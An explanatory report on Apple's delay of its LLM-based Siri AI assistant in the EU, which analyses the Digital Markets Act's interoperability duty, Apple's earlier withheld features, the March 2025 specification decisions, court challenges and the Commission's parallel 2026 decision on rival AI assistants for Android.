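# Apple's delay of Siri AI in the European Union

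## Siri AI and the EU law that applies to it

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant that runs on large language models, draws on the user's own data and can act inside apps. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and said the same day that it would not initially be available on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the European Union. iOS 27, the iPhone software that includes Siri AI elsewhere, reached the EU without it in September, and in early December Apple still had no date for its release there. Apple has also held back HomeView, a smart home display that depends on the assistant. The company blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation that places fixed duties on the largest digital platforms so that rivals can compete on them. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces the DMA, rejects this explanation. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 9 June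 that the decision was Apple's alone and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

### What the new assistant does

The old Siri handled a fairly fixed set of requests, such as setting a timer or placing a call. Avi Greengart, an analyst at the advisory firm Techsponential, called it "relatively programmatic and limited in what it can do" in *Apple's New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had overtaken Siri.

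Apple's product announcement (2026) describes three abilities that matter for the dispute. Siri AI can answer questions using personal data, for example by finding a restaurant a friend recommended in a text message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can read the screen, so someone who has just received a message about a potluck can ask what to bring without explaining the message. It can also act across apps, for instance by drafting an email, adding a recipe to Notes, or editing a set of photos and sending them to someone. If another company connects its app to Spotlight, Apple's system-wide search, Siri AI can search that app's content too.

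Siri AI also has features closer to those of an ordinary chatbot. It answers general questions from the web and keeps past conversations in its own app. It identifies things through the camera, and it writes or proofreads text almost anywhere the user types. Even the writing tool uses private material, since in Mail and Messages it can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person, including the punctuation.

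### Device, cloud and Google's part

Siri AI runs partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. A component Apple calls the system orchestrator connects it to the Spotlight index, a searchable record of the user's content, and to the App Toolbox, both of which stay entirely on the device. Apple does not define the App Toolbox in the announcement, but judging by the name and context, it is probably the catalogue of actions that apps make available to the assistant.

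Some of the language models, which Apple calls Apple Foundation Models, run on the phone or computer, and others run on servers under a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that nobody stores the user's personal data under this system, that nobody, including Apple, can see it, and that outside experts can check this. Apple does not say in the announcement which requests stay on the device. When someone asks for that hotel confirmation number, the phone searches its own index, but if a server model has to write the answer, the phone presumably sends it the relevant text along with the question.

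Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, or an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip (the iPad mini with the A17 Pro and the MacBook Neo also qualify). Apple's strongest on-device model, which adds more expressive voices and better dictation, needs newer hardware, such as the iPhone 17 Pro or a Mac with an M3 chip and 12 gigabytes of memory. Apple planned the first release as a beta in English.

Apple's announcement does not mention Google, but Apple built the overhaul through a partnership with Google, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). *Apple's New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* adds that Google's Gemini helps power the underlying model. The index, the orchestrator and the links into apps belong to Apple's operating systems. These parts matter much more to the legal question than the model does, because the DMA duty at issue concerns the operating system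 features that Apple's own services can use, and would be the same if Apple had trained every model itself.

### The access it needs

Apple's separate statement on the EU, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), lists the powers the company believes it would have to give any rival assistant: reading and sending messages, making purchases, opening files and carrying out actions in any app. The product announcement implies several more. The left column of the table below comes from that announcement, and the right column is an inference from what each feature does.

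| What Siri AI does | Access to the system that this needs |
|---|---|
| Finds a detail in an old email, message or photo | A searchable index of the user's content, including content from other companies' apps |
| Answers a question about what is on the screen | The contents of the display, whichever app is open |
| Drafts an email, shares photos, adds a note | The ability to trigger actions inside other apps |
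| Responds to "Hey Siri", the side button or a swipe | A microphone that listens for the wake phrase, a hardware button and a system gesture |
| Answers questions about what the camera sees | A mode inside Apple's own Camera app |
| Writes and proofreads wherever the user types | Text fields across the system, and past correspondence if it is to match the user's tone |
| Splits a bill with friends (in the United States) | Apple's payment service |

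An ordinary iPhone app can ask for access to the user's camera, microphone or photo library, but it cannot search the user's text messages or operate other apps at will. A company that wanted to sell an iPhone assistant as capable as Siri AI would therefore need Apple to grant most of the access listed in the right-hand column.

### How the DMA picks its targets

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (Regulation 2022/1925) sets companies' duties in advance. The Commission names the companies that the rules bind, and each then has six months to meet the same list of duties. Under ordinary competition law, an authority instead investigates a company's conduct after the fact and has to show that it did harm.

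A company on that list is a gatekeeper. To qualify, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a platform that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched position or be about to gain one. A company is presumed to qualify if it meets certain thresholds. It must have an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years in a row. A company that meets these thresholds can still try to show that it does not qualify, and the Commission can designate a service that falls below them after a market investigation.

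Apple is a gatekeeper, but the duties apply only to its four designated services, which the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists as the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. The Commission designated iOS, Safari and the App Store on 5 September 2023. Apple's *European Digital Markets Act (DMA)* gives the same date, but many accounts give 6 September, when the Commission announced the first round of gatekeepers.

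iPadOS followed on 29 April 2024 by the other route. It fell short of the numerical thresholds, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained, so the Commission spent almost eight months investigating whether it was an important gateway all the same. It decided that it was, which gave Apple until late October 2024 to comply on the iPad.

The Commission does not designate every Apple service it considers. It chose not to designate iMessage after hearing Apple's arguments, and it made the same decision in 2026 about Apple Ads and Apple Maps, which Apple had notified the previous November (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026).

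Siri is not a designated service. The DMA has a category for virtual assistants, but the Commission has listed no Apple product under it. The rules instead apply to Siri AI through iOS and iPadOS, which are designated as operating systems. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives its general position that existing duties already cover AI to the extent that a gatekeeper has embedded it in a designated service.

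The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking a duty, and up to 20% if the gatekeeper commits the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, to force compliance with a decision. After three findings of non-compliance within eight years, other remedies become possible, including, as a last resort, an order to sell part of the business.

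### Article 6(7) and its proviso

The dispute centres on Article 6(7), the interoperability duty. A gatekeeper must give other providers of services and hardware free and effective access to the same hardware and software features that its own services and hardware can use, where those features are controlled through its designated operating system. The duty applies whether or not a feature is formally part of the operating system. A connection that is nominally available but works badly would not meet the duty, because access must be effective.

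Article 6(7) requires Apple to let others use whatever features its own services can use, but it sets no minimum list of features that every phone must open. If Siri AI can search a user's messages on iPhones in the EU, the makers of ChatGPT or Claude can demand equivalent access. They cannot make that demand on the basis of Siri AI's new abilities if it is not available there. Because the article does not oblige Apple to launch a product, the text gives some support both to the Commission, which says that the DMA does not ban a launch, and to Apple, which says that a launch would trigger a duty to open up.

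Article 6(7) also allows the gatekeeper to take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" so that interoperability does not compromise the integrity of the operating system, the virtual assistant or the hardware and software features concerned, provided that it duly justifies them. Apple therefore has to show that a given safeguard is needed and that a less restrictive one would not be enough. Its proposed Trusted System Agent, an intermediary between rival assistants and the user's data and apps, would have to pass that test.

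The scope of the proviso in Article 6(7) is less clear than either side's public statements suggest, because Article 2 does not define "integrity". Other parts of the law use broader wording. Article 7, on connecting messaging services, lets a gatekeeper protect the "integrity, security and privacy" of its service. Article 6(4), on outside apps and app stores, separately allows settings that help users protect their security. Article 6(7) mentions only integrity. A strict reader could conclude that EU legislators meant to give gatekeepers less room here, and that a worry about what a rival might do with someone's emails falls outside the proviso. A more generous reader would answer that an assistant that attackers can turn against its owner plainly compromises the integrity of the phone.

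Under Article 8(1), a gatekeeper must still make sure that its compliance measures respect other law, in particular the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and EU rules on the confidentiality of communications and cybersecurity. If a rival needs the user's consent to process personal data, Article 13 requires the gatekeeper to help it obtain that consent or find another way to comply with privacy law. The gatekeeper may not make the request more burdensome than the one for its own service. Apple may therefore show users a consent screen for a rival assistant, as long as it is no more burdensome than the one for Siri.

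The law leaves little room for delay. The Commission can suspend a duty only if exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control threaten the economic viability of its business in the EU, and it can grant an exemption only on grounds of public health or public security. For messaging services, the law allows extra time if a gatekeeper shows that it needs the time to keep the connection secure. Article 6 has no such clause, which is a problem for Apple because its proposals included a gradual opening over 18 months.

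Apple also challenged the duty itself after the 2023 designation, asking the EU's General Court to annul the designation of iOS insofar as it imposed Article 6(7), or else to declare the Article inapplicable, according to a notice on EUR-Lex. The Commission still insisted on the duty when it responded about Siri AI in the summer of 2026.

### How a specification decision works

Article 6(7) is only a few sentences long and an iPhone has many features, so it can be unclear what compliance means in practice. When it is, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, which sets out the measures a gatekeeper must take. The Commission can start the procedure itself or at the gatekeeper's request, though it may refuse such a request. It must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within three months of opening the procedure, and it then publishes a summary so that competitors and others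 can comment. It must adopt the final decision within six months of opening the procedure. The measures must be effective and proportionate to the gatekeeper's circumstances, and the Commission can reopen the matter if the facts change or the measures do not work.

Such a decision carries no fine, because the Commission takes no position in it on whether the company has broken the law. The decision is still binding, and a gatekeeper that ignores the specified measures risks a non-compliance decision, which can carry the full range of penalties.

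Apple has already been through two such proceedings, both opened by the Commission in September 2024. The first covered nine iOS connectivity features, and the second covered how Apple handles developers' requests for access. The first produced detailed instructions, including on letting other companies' smartwatches show iPhone notifications with pictures and send replies, and on letting developers offer substitutes for AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files between nearby devices. The Commission consulted Apple, developers and security experts in the process.

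Neither decision deals with AI assistants. The Commission has adopted one that does, for Google's Android, but it binds only Google. Apple and the Commission are therefore arguing about Siri AI based on the general wording of Article 6(7), which doesn't specify which features Apple would have to open, what form the access should take or when it should be working. A specification decision for iOS would settle those points, and either side can legally start the procedure.

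### Why the Mac has Siri AI and the iPhone does not

The availability of Siri AI in the EU follows the Commission's list of designated services almost exactly.

| Operating system | Designated under the DMA | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 (iPhone) | Yes, since 5 September 2023 | No |
| iPadOS 27 (iPad) | Yes, since 29 April 2024 | No |
| macOS 27 (Mac) | No | Yes |
| visionOS 27 (Vision Pro) | No | Yes |
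| watchOS 27 (Apple Watch) | No | No |

Apple's June statements don't explain why it treats the Mac and the Vision Pro differently from the iPhone. Two news articles attribute the difference to designation: *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026), from the French site MacGeneration, and *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (Mayo, 2026), written for 9to5Mac on the day of the announcement. This explanation fits well because, on a Mac, Apple can give Siri AI whatever access it likes without owing the same access to anyone else under Article 6(7).

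The Apple Watch will not initially receive Siri AI in the EU, even though watchOS is not on the list of systems designated under the gatekeeper rules. Apple states that Siri AI on watchOS 27 needs a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU qualifies. Apple's Irish website describes Siri AI as "Not initially available in the EU on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS". Mayo incorrectly reported that the watch would receive the feature in the EU because its software is also outside the gatekeeper rules. Developers located in the EU cannot test Siri AI features for their apps on iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or watchOS 27 either.

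The Mac falls outside the rules partly because of a dispute over definitions in 2023. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Seeks to Challenge its Designation Under the DMA*, Apple argued then that it ran five separate operating systems, for phones, tablets, computers, watches and televisions. In July of that year, the European Commission was provisionally inclined to designate iOS and iPadOS, and did not name the Mac's software. The law does not exempt desktop computers as such. Microsoft's Windows is a designated service, and the Commission can designate a system that misses the thresholds, as it did with iPadOS. If it did the same with macOS, Apple would have to give rivals the access that Siri AI has on the Mac, or reconsider offering Siri AI there.

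### Which laws the two sides cite

Apple's statement on the delay names only the DMA. The Commission's published answer on Siri AI also relies only on the DMA, which the Commission interprets as requiring Apple to give third parties access to features equivalent to Siri's if the user consents. Neither text mentions the GDPR or the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

Siri AI's availability on the Mac is a further reason to doubt that the GDPR or the AI Act is the obstacle. Both laws apply to a product whatever operating system it runs on. If Siri AI's handling of personal data broke the GDPR, or its models broke the AI Act, Apple would have the same problem on macOS 27, where it offers the assistant in the EU. The legal difference between the Mac and the iPhone is Apple's duty towards competitors.

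The Commission has come closest to invoking other law in Regnier's remark, quoted by PYMNTS in June, that Apple "was simply unable to develop interoperability solutions that meet essential EU privacy and security ...". He named no statute, but Article 8(1) of the DMA, which refers to the GDPR and to cybersecurity law, is the obvious candidate. Regnier was faulting Apple's own plan for giving rivals access on privacy and security grounds, although in this dispute Apple is usually seen as arguing for privacy and the Commission for competition.

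## Features Apple withheld from the EU in 2024 and 2025

On 21 June 2024, two years before Siri AI, Apple told reporters that it did not expect to release three other features in the EU that year, and it blamed the same law. The first, Apple Intelligence, is Apple's wider set of AI features, on which it later built Siri AI. The second, iPhone Mirroring, shows the phone's screen on a Mac and lets the user operate the phone from there. The third, an improved version of SharePlay Screen Sharing, lets one person see another's screen during a call and control the device remotely.

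### The reason Apple gave, and the reply

Apple said it feared that the DMA's interoperability requirements "could force us to compromise the integrity of our products" and so put users' privacy and data at risk, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). The proviso to Article 6(7) of the DMA also uses the word "integrity". Apple did not say which feature a rival might ask for, or what would go wrong if the rival got it.

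That left developers and Apple writers guessing, and *No Apple Intelligence or iPhone Mirroring in EU at Launch* (2024) collects dozens of their reactions. Ian Betteridge asked which part of the DMA Apple Intelligence would break. Jeff Johnson asked why mirroring was a problem when Universal Control, an older feature for working across several Apple devices, was not. Matthaus Woolard thought the law was unclear about whether Apple would have to publish tools so that Windows and Linux developers could build iPhone mirroring too. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, argued that Apple would be reckless to launch an integrated feature before it was certain the feature was legal, because the DMA's fines are heavy and the Commission gives no such assurance in advance. Betteridge answered that companies can and do talk to the Commission before a release.

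Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple would deploy AI where it had no obligation to enable competition. She called this "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already" (quoted in Gruber, 2025). heise's *Apple Intelligence* reports that she was answering a question at a conference in Brussels the week after the announcement.

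When the Fortune journalist David Meyer asked the Commission in August what the precise legal problem was, a spokesperson told him only that it does not comment on companies' individual decisions. In *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*, Meyer (2024) pointed out that Apple could have answered Vestager by describing a specific threat but had not. He also found Apple's decision commercially puzzling, because the EU had about 20 times as many iPhone and iPad users as Mac users, and the AI features were a main reason to buy that year's iPhone.

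### How Apple Intelligence reached EU iPhones

Apple released Apple Intelligence elsewhere on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1, in US English only (Apple, 2024). That day, about four months after its warning, Apple said in its Irish press release that Mac users in the EU could use the features immediately and that iPhones and iPads there would start to get them in April (quoted in *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April*). The features arrived slightly early, on 31 March 2025, with iOS 18.4 (Apple, 2025), 154 days after the first release.

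How much EU users lost in those five months depended on their language. Apple added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish on 31 March, the day of the EU launch, so users who wanted Apple Intelligence in those languages would have waited until then anyway. Users happy with US English lost the full five months. Irish users were in between, because Apple added localised English for Ireland in December 2024. The EU launch did not include support for Polish, Dutch or Greek.

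Some critics concluded that there had been no real delay. *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* (2025) includes the argument that Apple needed the time to train its models on new languages and that the regulatory explanation was largely for show. But Apple let EU Mac users run the features in US English from October, and it could have done the same for iPhone users if language had been the only obstacle. Apple probably lost little by waiting, though, because it still needed time to add languages.

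It is harder to establish what changed to allow the launch. The text of Article 6(7) stayed the same. The Commission adopted its two specification decisions for Apple on 19 March 2025, twelve days before the launch, but neither deals with AI assistants. Apple had also announced the April date almost five months before those decisions. Gruber suggested that the change of leadership at the Commission might have helped, since Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, was far quieter about the law. That doesn't fit the dates well either, because Apple had promised April before Ribera took office in December 2024.

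Apple mentioned no concession to rivals in its launch announcement. EU users received the assistant with optional ChatGPT integration, as users did elsewhere, but could not replace Apple's AI with another company's. Gruber wrote that Apple had feared being required to allow such a replacement. He found it hard to see why the Commission would require alternatives to AirDrop but not to Apple Intelligence.

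In October 2024 Apple was still promising a Siri that would draw on personal context, understand what was on the screen and take hundreds of actions in and across apps. By March 2025 it had postponed those abilities worldwide. The version that reached EU iPhones could rewrite text, make images, summarise emails and hold a somewhat better conversation, but it could not find a detail in the user's messages and then act on it in another company's app. The missing abilities would have given rivals their strongest claim under Article 6(7), so Apple may have judged the remaining legal risk acceptable without them.

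At a 2025 workshop on its DMA compliance, Apple still blamed the delay on the Commission's broad interpretation of Article 6(7), according to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

### iPhone Mirroring, Live Translation and Maps

The other two features from the June 2024 announcement did not arrive with iOS 18.4. iDrop News' *The EU Will Finally Get Apple Intelligence* found neither in the final test version. In September 2025 Apple added three more features to the list. Live Translation with AirPods uses the AI on an iPhone to translate what people nearby are saying. Visited Places and Preferred Routes, both in Apple Maps, keep a record of the user's movements on the device.

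Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) gives more specific reasons for each of these than the single sentence from 2024. The table lists those reasons and the length of each delay. Where a feature had not arrived, the last column gives the most recent confirmed date.

| Feature | Apple's stated reason | Delay in the EU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | Interoperability duties could compromise product integrity, privacy and data security | 154 days | Available since 31 March 2025 |
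| iPhone Mirroring | No secure way found to offer it on non-Apple devices without risking all the data on the phone | At least 19 months from September 2024 | Still withheld in April 2026 |
| SharePlay Screen Sharing improvements | The same general reason as for Apple Intelligence | At least six months from September 2024 | Still missing in March 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | Extra engineering needed to keep conversations from other companies and developers | About three months | Available since December 2025, with iOS 26.2 |
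| Visited Places and Preferred Routes | No way found to share them with developers without exposing users' locations | Withheld when iOS 26 came out in September 2025 | Still withheld later that month |

In Apple's account, each feature is safe because the data stays within Apple's own hardware and software, and the DMA would require the company to let that data out. AP (2025) explained that, for Live Translation, the DMA would have required Apple to make the feature work with other companies' wireless earbuds. Apple described this as work its teams had not finished, rather than as impossible, and the feature came to the EU before the end of the year.

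iPhone Mirroring has proved more stubborn. It runs partly on a Mac, but the DMA's duties apply to the phone at the other end. If a Mac can display and operate an iPhone, the maker of a Windows laptop can ask for the same access. That access covers practically everything the owner can see or do on the phone. In April 2026 a senior Apple official warned that some iPhone features might stay out of Europe unless privacy watchdogs had a say in the Commission's decisions, according to Newman (2026), in *Apple’s iPhone features in EU depend on privacy watchdogs’ DMA involvement*.

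Apple also claimed in September 2025 that it had suggested changes to protect users' data in these features and that the Commission had rejected them. Apple wrote that the DMA made it illegal to release the features to its own users before they worked on other companies' products. Much of the argument over Siri AI is about whether the law is that strict about timing, and the two decisions of March 2025 are the best guide to what the Commission requires in practice.

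### The March 2025 specification decisions

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) describes the first decision, on the nine connectivity features, as a way to help Apple comply and to make watches, headphones and televisions of all brands work better with iPhones. The Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* lists the deadlines for each feature, which run from 2025 to 2027.

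| iOS feature | What other companies can offer with it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Watches that show iPhone notifications and let the user react to them | Test version by end of 2025, complete by 1 June 2026 |
| Background execution | Companion apps that keep a device up to date while the user does something else | Partly by end of 2025, complete with iOS 27 and by end of 2026 at the latest |
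| Automatic audio switching | Headphones that move between a phone and a computer | 1 June 2026, with one function due 1 June 2027 |
| Fast direct Wi-Fi | Transfers of large files, or casting from virtual reality glasses to an iPhone | First standard in iOS 26, the next one after its publication |
| Close-range file transfer | Alternatives to AirDrop | Partly by 1 June 2026, complete with iOS 27 and by end of 2026 at the latest |
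| Media casting | Alternatives to AirPlay, Apple's system for sending video and sound to other screens and speakers | iOS 27, and by end of 2026 at the latest |
| Short-range radio (NFC) reading and writing | Rings or bracelets that can make payments | iOS 26, and by end of 2025 at the latest |
| Pairing by proximity | Headsets that connect when the user holds them near the phone | Test version by end of 2025, for all users by 1 June 2026 |
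| Automatic Wi-Fi connection | Devices that join networks the iPhone already knows | End of 2025, with further information due 1 June 2026 |

Apple must provide all of this free, with complete documentation, and it may not make setup harder for rival products than for its own. When Apple adds a function to one of the nine features, other companies must get it as soon as Apple's own products do, so Apple is right that it cannot give itself a head start on those features.

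The second decision covers everything else a developer might want from iOS or iPadOS. Apple had set up a form for developers to request access, and it judged each request individually. *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how developers couldn't see beforehand which features were available and had no guarantee of an answer or of a date for one. The Commission kept the form but added a timetable.

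Before making a formal request, a developer can now ask Apple for a technical reference on how a feature works for Apple's own products, and Apple must publish the answer for all developers. After a formal request, Apple has 20 working days to decide whether the request is eligible and 40 to send a project plan. The developer can comment on the plan within five working days. Development must take no more than 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on its complexity, and the finished solution must go into the next suitable software update. The whole process may take at most 24 months.

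If Apple rejects a request, it must explain why and notify the Commission. The developer has 15 working days to appeal to an internal Apple board, which must decide within 30. After that, the two sides can go to an independent conciliator, and Apple pays the costs of small and medium-sized companies. Apple must also keep developers' confidential information from the teams that build its competing products. Most of these rules applied from 20 May 2025, and a public tracker lists the requests made since then that developers agreed to show.

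The Free Software Foundation Europe, a non-profit that campaigns for software anyone may use and modify, was disappointed that the final decision set long deadlines and weaker documentation duties than it wanted (FSFE, 2025). A small project that needs access to an iPhone feature could wait two years for it.

The 24-month limit also complicates Apple's claim that it is not allowed to release a feature until rivals have it. Apple's own products can keep using an existing feature during those two years while a competitor waits for access. The Commission might not accept such a wait for a brand-new feature, since improvements to features that Apple has already opened must reach everyone at the same time. But the Commission evidently accepts that interoperability can take a long time to build.

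### Apple's court challenge

Apple asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) lists the cases as T-354/25 and T-359/25 and notes that Apple objects to the technical measures on Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. The better documented case, T-359/25, concerns the request process. Apple brought it in May 2025.

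According to Kirkwood, Apple's broadest argument in that case is that Article 6(7) conflicts with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and with proportionality, the principle that a law may not restrict freedom more than its purpose requires. If so, any decision based on the article would also be invalid. Apple also argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and misread the article, and it objects in particular to the timelines and technical references. In its decision, the Commission reasoned that the DMA expressly allows it to specify these duties, and that Apple made this necessary by choosing to wait for requests instead of opening its system proactively. On intellectual property, it found that none of the measures would let a developer copy Apple's technology or see its source code.

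On 8 July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's older case against its 2023 designation. According to the CJEU's *Digital services* (2026), the court held Apple's challenge to Article 6(7) inadmissible because that article was not the legal basis of the designation. The court therefore did not decide whether the interoperability duty is lawful.

That question is still open in Case T-359/25, which FSFE's *DMA* listed as ongoing in early December 2026. In May 2026 the court allowed the FSFE to join the case on the Commission's side. Apple must meet the deadlines in the meantime, because such a challenge does not suspend the decision.

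### The call to repeal the law

In its 24 September response to the Commission's call for comments on its 2025 review of the DMA, Apple (2025) recommended that the EU repeal the DMA and replace it with a more suitable law. Failing that, it wanted an independent agency to take over enforcement from the Commission, and the enforcer to be required to consult the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies on privacy and security issues. It also asked for a general proportionality test and for the repeal or complete overhaul of several articles, including Article 6(7).

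Apple wrote that the Commission had forced it to let companies collect the full content of users' notifications and a history of their Wi-Fi passwords. The first decision does require Apple to pass notifications to other companies' watches, which cannot display a message without receiving it. It also requires the iPhone to share the names and passwords of saved networks with connected devices, which the Commission describes as a way to get a new device online without typing in a password. Apple is right that sensitive data leaves its control, but the word "history" makes the shared data sound like a log of the user's movements.

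Apple also warned that it might in future be unable to offer some products and features in the EU at all, especially in fast-moving fields such as artificial intelligence.

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it had "absolutely no intention" of repealing the law, AP reported, and that nothing in the DMA required companies to lower their privacy or security standards. He complained that Apple had contested "every little bit" of the DMA since it took effect, according to Engadget's *EU tells Apple it has "no intention" of repealing the Digital Markets*. By then the Commission had fined Apple €500 million in an App Store case.

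### What the earlier delays predict for Siri AI

Apple Intelligence and Live Translation both reached EU iPhones within six months, while Article 6(7) was still in force and without a court ruling in Apple's favour. Live Translation is the more telling case because Apple said in September 2025 that the Commission had rejected its proposals for features including that one, then released it in the EU that December. Apple made a similar complaint about Siri AI in June 2026. On this record, such a complaint is weak evidence that a delay will be long.

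Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for open competition on the web, calls Apple's withholding of features a bluff. It argues that Apple may hold back the occasional "token feature" but will not seriously endanger its profitable iPhone sales in Europe. This argument fits Apple Intelligence, which Apple was using to sell new phones. It fits iPhone Mirroring less well, because a bluff would be unlikely to last 19 months without winning a concession, although Apple may lose few sales by withholding that feature.

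Siri AI and iPhone Mirroring both need access to the contents of the screen and the ability to operate other companies' apps. A careless or malicious rival with equivalent access could do a lot of damage. If the depth of access determines how long Apple waits, the better precedent for Siri AI is iPhone Mirroring, which was still missing from the EU in April 2026.

The comparison with 2024, which Bloomberg's Mark Gurman has also drawn, has limits. Apple named a month for the EU launch of Apple Intelligence on the day it first released the software anywhere. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) stressed that Siri AI had no EU timeline when Apple announced it, and Siri AI still had none in December. The loss to EU users may again be smaller at first because Siri AI also began in English, but that will matter less as Apple adds other languages. The most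 important difference is that Apple's own assistant did not yet have access to messages and apps in 2024, so that case did not test whether a rival could demand the same access.

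## The parallel case on AI assistants for Android, 2026

In 2026 the Commission answered much of that question for Android, Google's phone operating system. On 27 January it opened a case on how Google must let rival AI services use the same parts of Android that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. The Commission based the case on Article 6(7), the interoperability duty at the centre of the Siri AI dispute (European Commission, *Commission opens proceedings to assist Google in complying with interoperability*, 2026). It used the specification procedure, as it had for Apple in 2024.

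According to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's Q&A on the outcome, about 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, and assistants are becoming a main way of using a phone. Google gives Gemini deep access to the system and largely denies it to other assistants, so the Commission concluded that rivals could not offer anything as useful.

The Commission published draft measures on 27 April. It asked outsiders on its consultation page, *DMA.100220*, whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing and whether the deadlines were realistic. Comments closed on 13 May, and the Commission adopted the binding decision on 16 July, eleven days before its own deadline.

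The draft listed thirteen Android features, and the final decision covers eleven. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts twelve in the final decision and treats the feature for proactive suggestions as dropped. More likely, the Commission merged two features into others, because its own list still includes both proactive suggestions and access to Google apps such as Gmail for rivals, under different headings.

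| Android feature | What it does | Who can use it, with the user's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Opens a service over whatever is on the screen, as Google's Circle to Search does | Any app |
| Always-on wake word | Starts an assistant by voice, even when the display is off | Any app |
| Central access to app data | Searches data that apps have stored on the phone | Google may require certification |
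| Context-aware intelligence | Offers help unprompted, as Google's Magic Cue does | Google may require certification |
| Ambient data | Supplies live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Any app |
| Structured on-device integration | Carries out set actions in apps, such as sending a message | Google may require certification |
| Screen automation | Operates apps by imitating the user | Google may require certification |
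| System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Google may require certification |
| System-level on-device models | Runs AI models that come with Android, including Gemini Nano | Any app |
| On-device model implementation | Runs another company's AI models on the phone | Any app |
| Background execution | Keeps tasks going while the user does something else | Any app |

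### Waking, reading and acting

A phone listens for "Hey Google" with a small, low-power chip, and a second check confirms the phrase. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None* explains that the draft would have opened both stages to rivals and let several wake words work at the same time, so that someone could use one assistant for shopping and another for travel. Under the draft, the chips' small memory could limit the number of wake words. That may be why the Commission gave Google until 1 August 2028 for simultaneous wake words. Everything else is due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features.

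Gemini can query AppSearch, a central store of data from the phone's apps, to find details such as a flight number in an email. Until now Google has let only the default assistant do this. Under the decision, a rival can search the store without being the default, but only for data that both the user and the app have chosen to share. A messaging company could therefore withhold its users' chats. With consent, rivals can also read the screen and use signals such as location, for example to suggest a restaurant while the user is chatting with a friend.

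An assistant can act inside an app in two ways. One is to call actions that the app's developer has defined. Google must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available to rivals in this way. The other is screen automation, which needs much less help from the developer. The assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and uses it as a person would. For example, it can read a shopping list in one app and order each item in a supermarket's app while the user does something else. If the assistant goes wrong, it could do as much damage as a stranger holding the unlocked phone.

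Google must provide all of this free and without extra setup steps, and must give rivals new functions when Gemini gets them. Apple has the same obligations for its nine connectivity features. Google's obligations also cover Android phones made by other manufacturers.

### Which safeguards Google may impose

The draft relied heavily on consent. It barred Google from using other protections to restrict an app's purpose or impose commercial terms. The final decision goes further for the five features marked in the table, allowing Google to require that an assistant meet published privacy, security and integrity standards before it gets access. Independent bodies can certify assistants alongside Google. Google must publish draft standards by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. From then on, each applicant must have an answer within four weeks.

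The standards can be broad. Wolters Kluwer reports that Google may ask whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and whether its developer keeps up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users. The same analysis warns that such standards are hard for the Commission to check and that they apply to the features a rival most needs to match Gemini.

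The Commission had been much stricter with Apple. In its March 2025 decision on connected devices, it held that legislators had deliberately left cybersecurity and data protection out of the proviso to Article 6(7) and kept only integrity. It also held that Apple could not choose who benefits from the duty, or justify a safeguard merely by arguing that outsiders cannot be trusted. Certifying a developer's security practices comes close to a test of trust. Wolters Kluwer prefers the explanation that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from watches and headphones. This is plausible because an agent, unlike a headset, could empty its user's bank account.

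### Google's objections

Google objected from the first day. Its competition counsel Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) in January that Android was "open by design" and that further rules, often driven by competitors' grievances, would compromise privacy, security and innovation. In April she called the draft an "unwarranted intervention" that would also raise costs, Beebom reported. On costs, the Commission says that phones can meet the measures with their existing hardware and that Google may not pass the work on to manufacturers.

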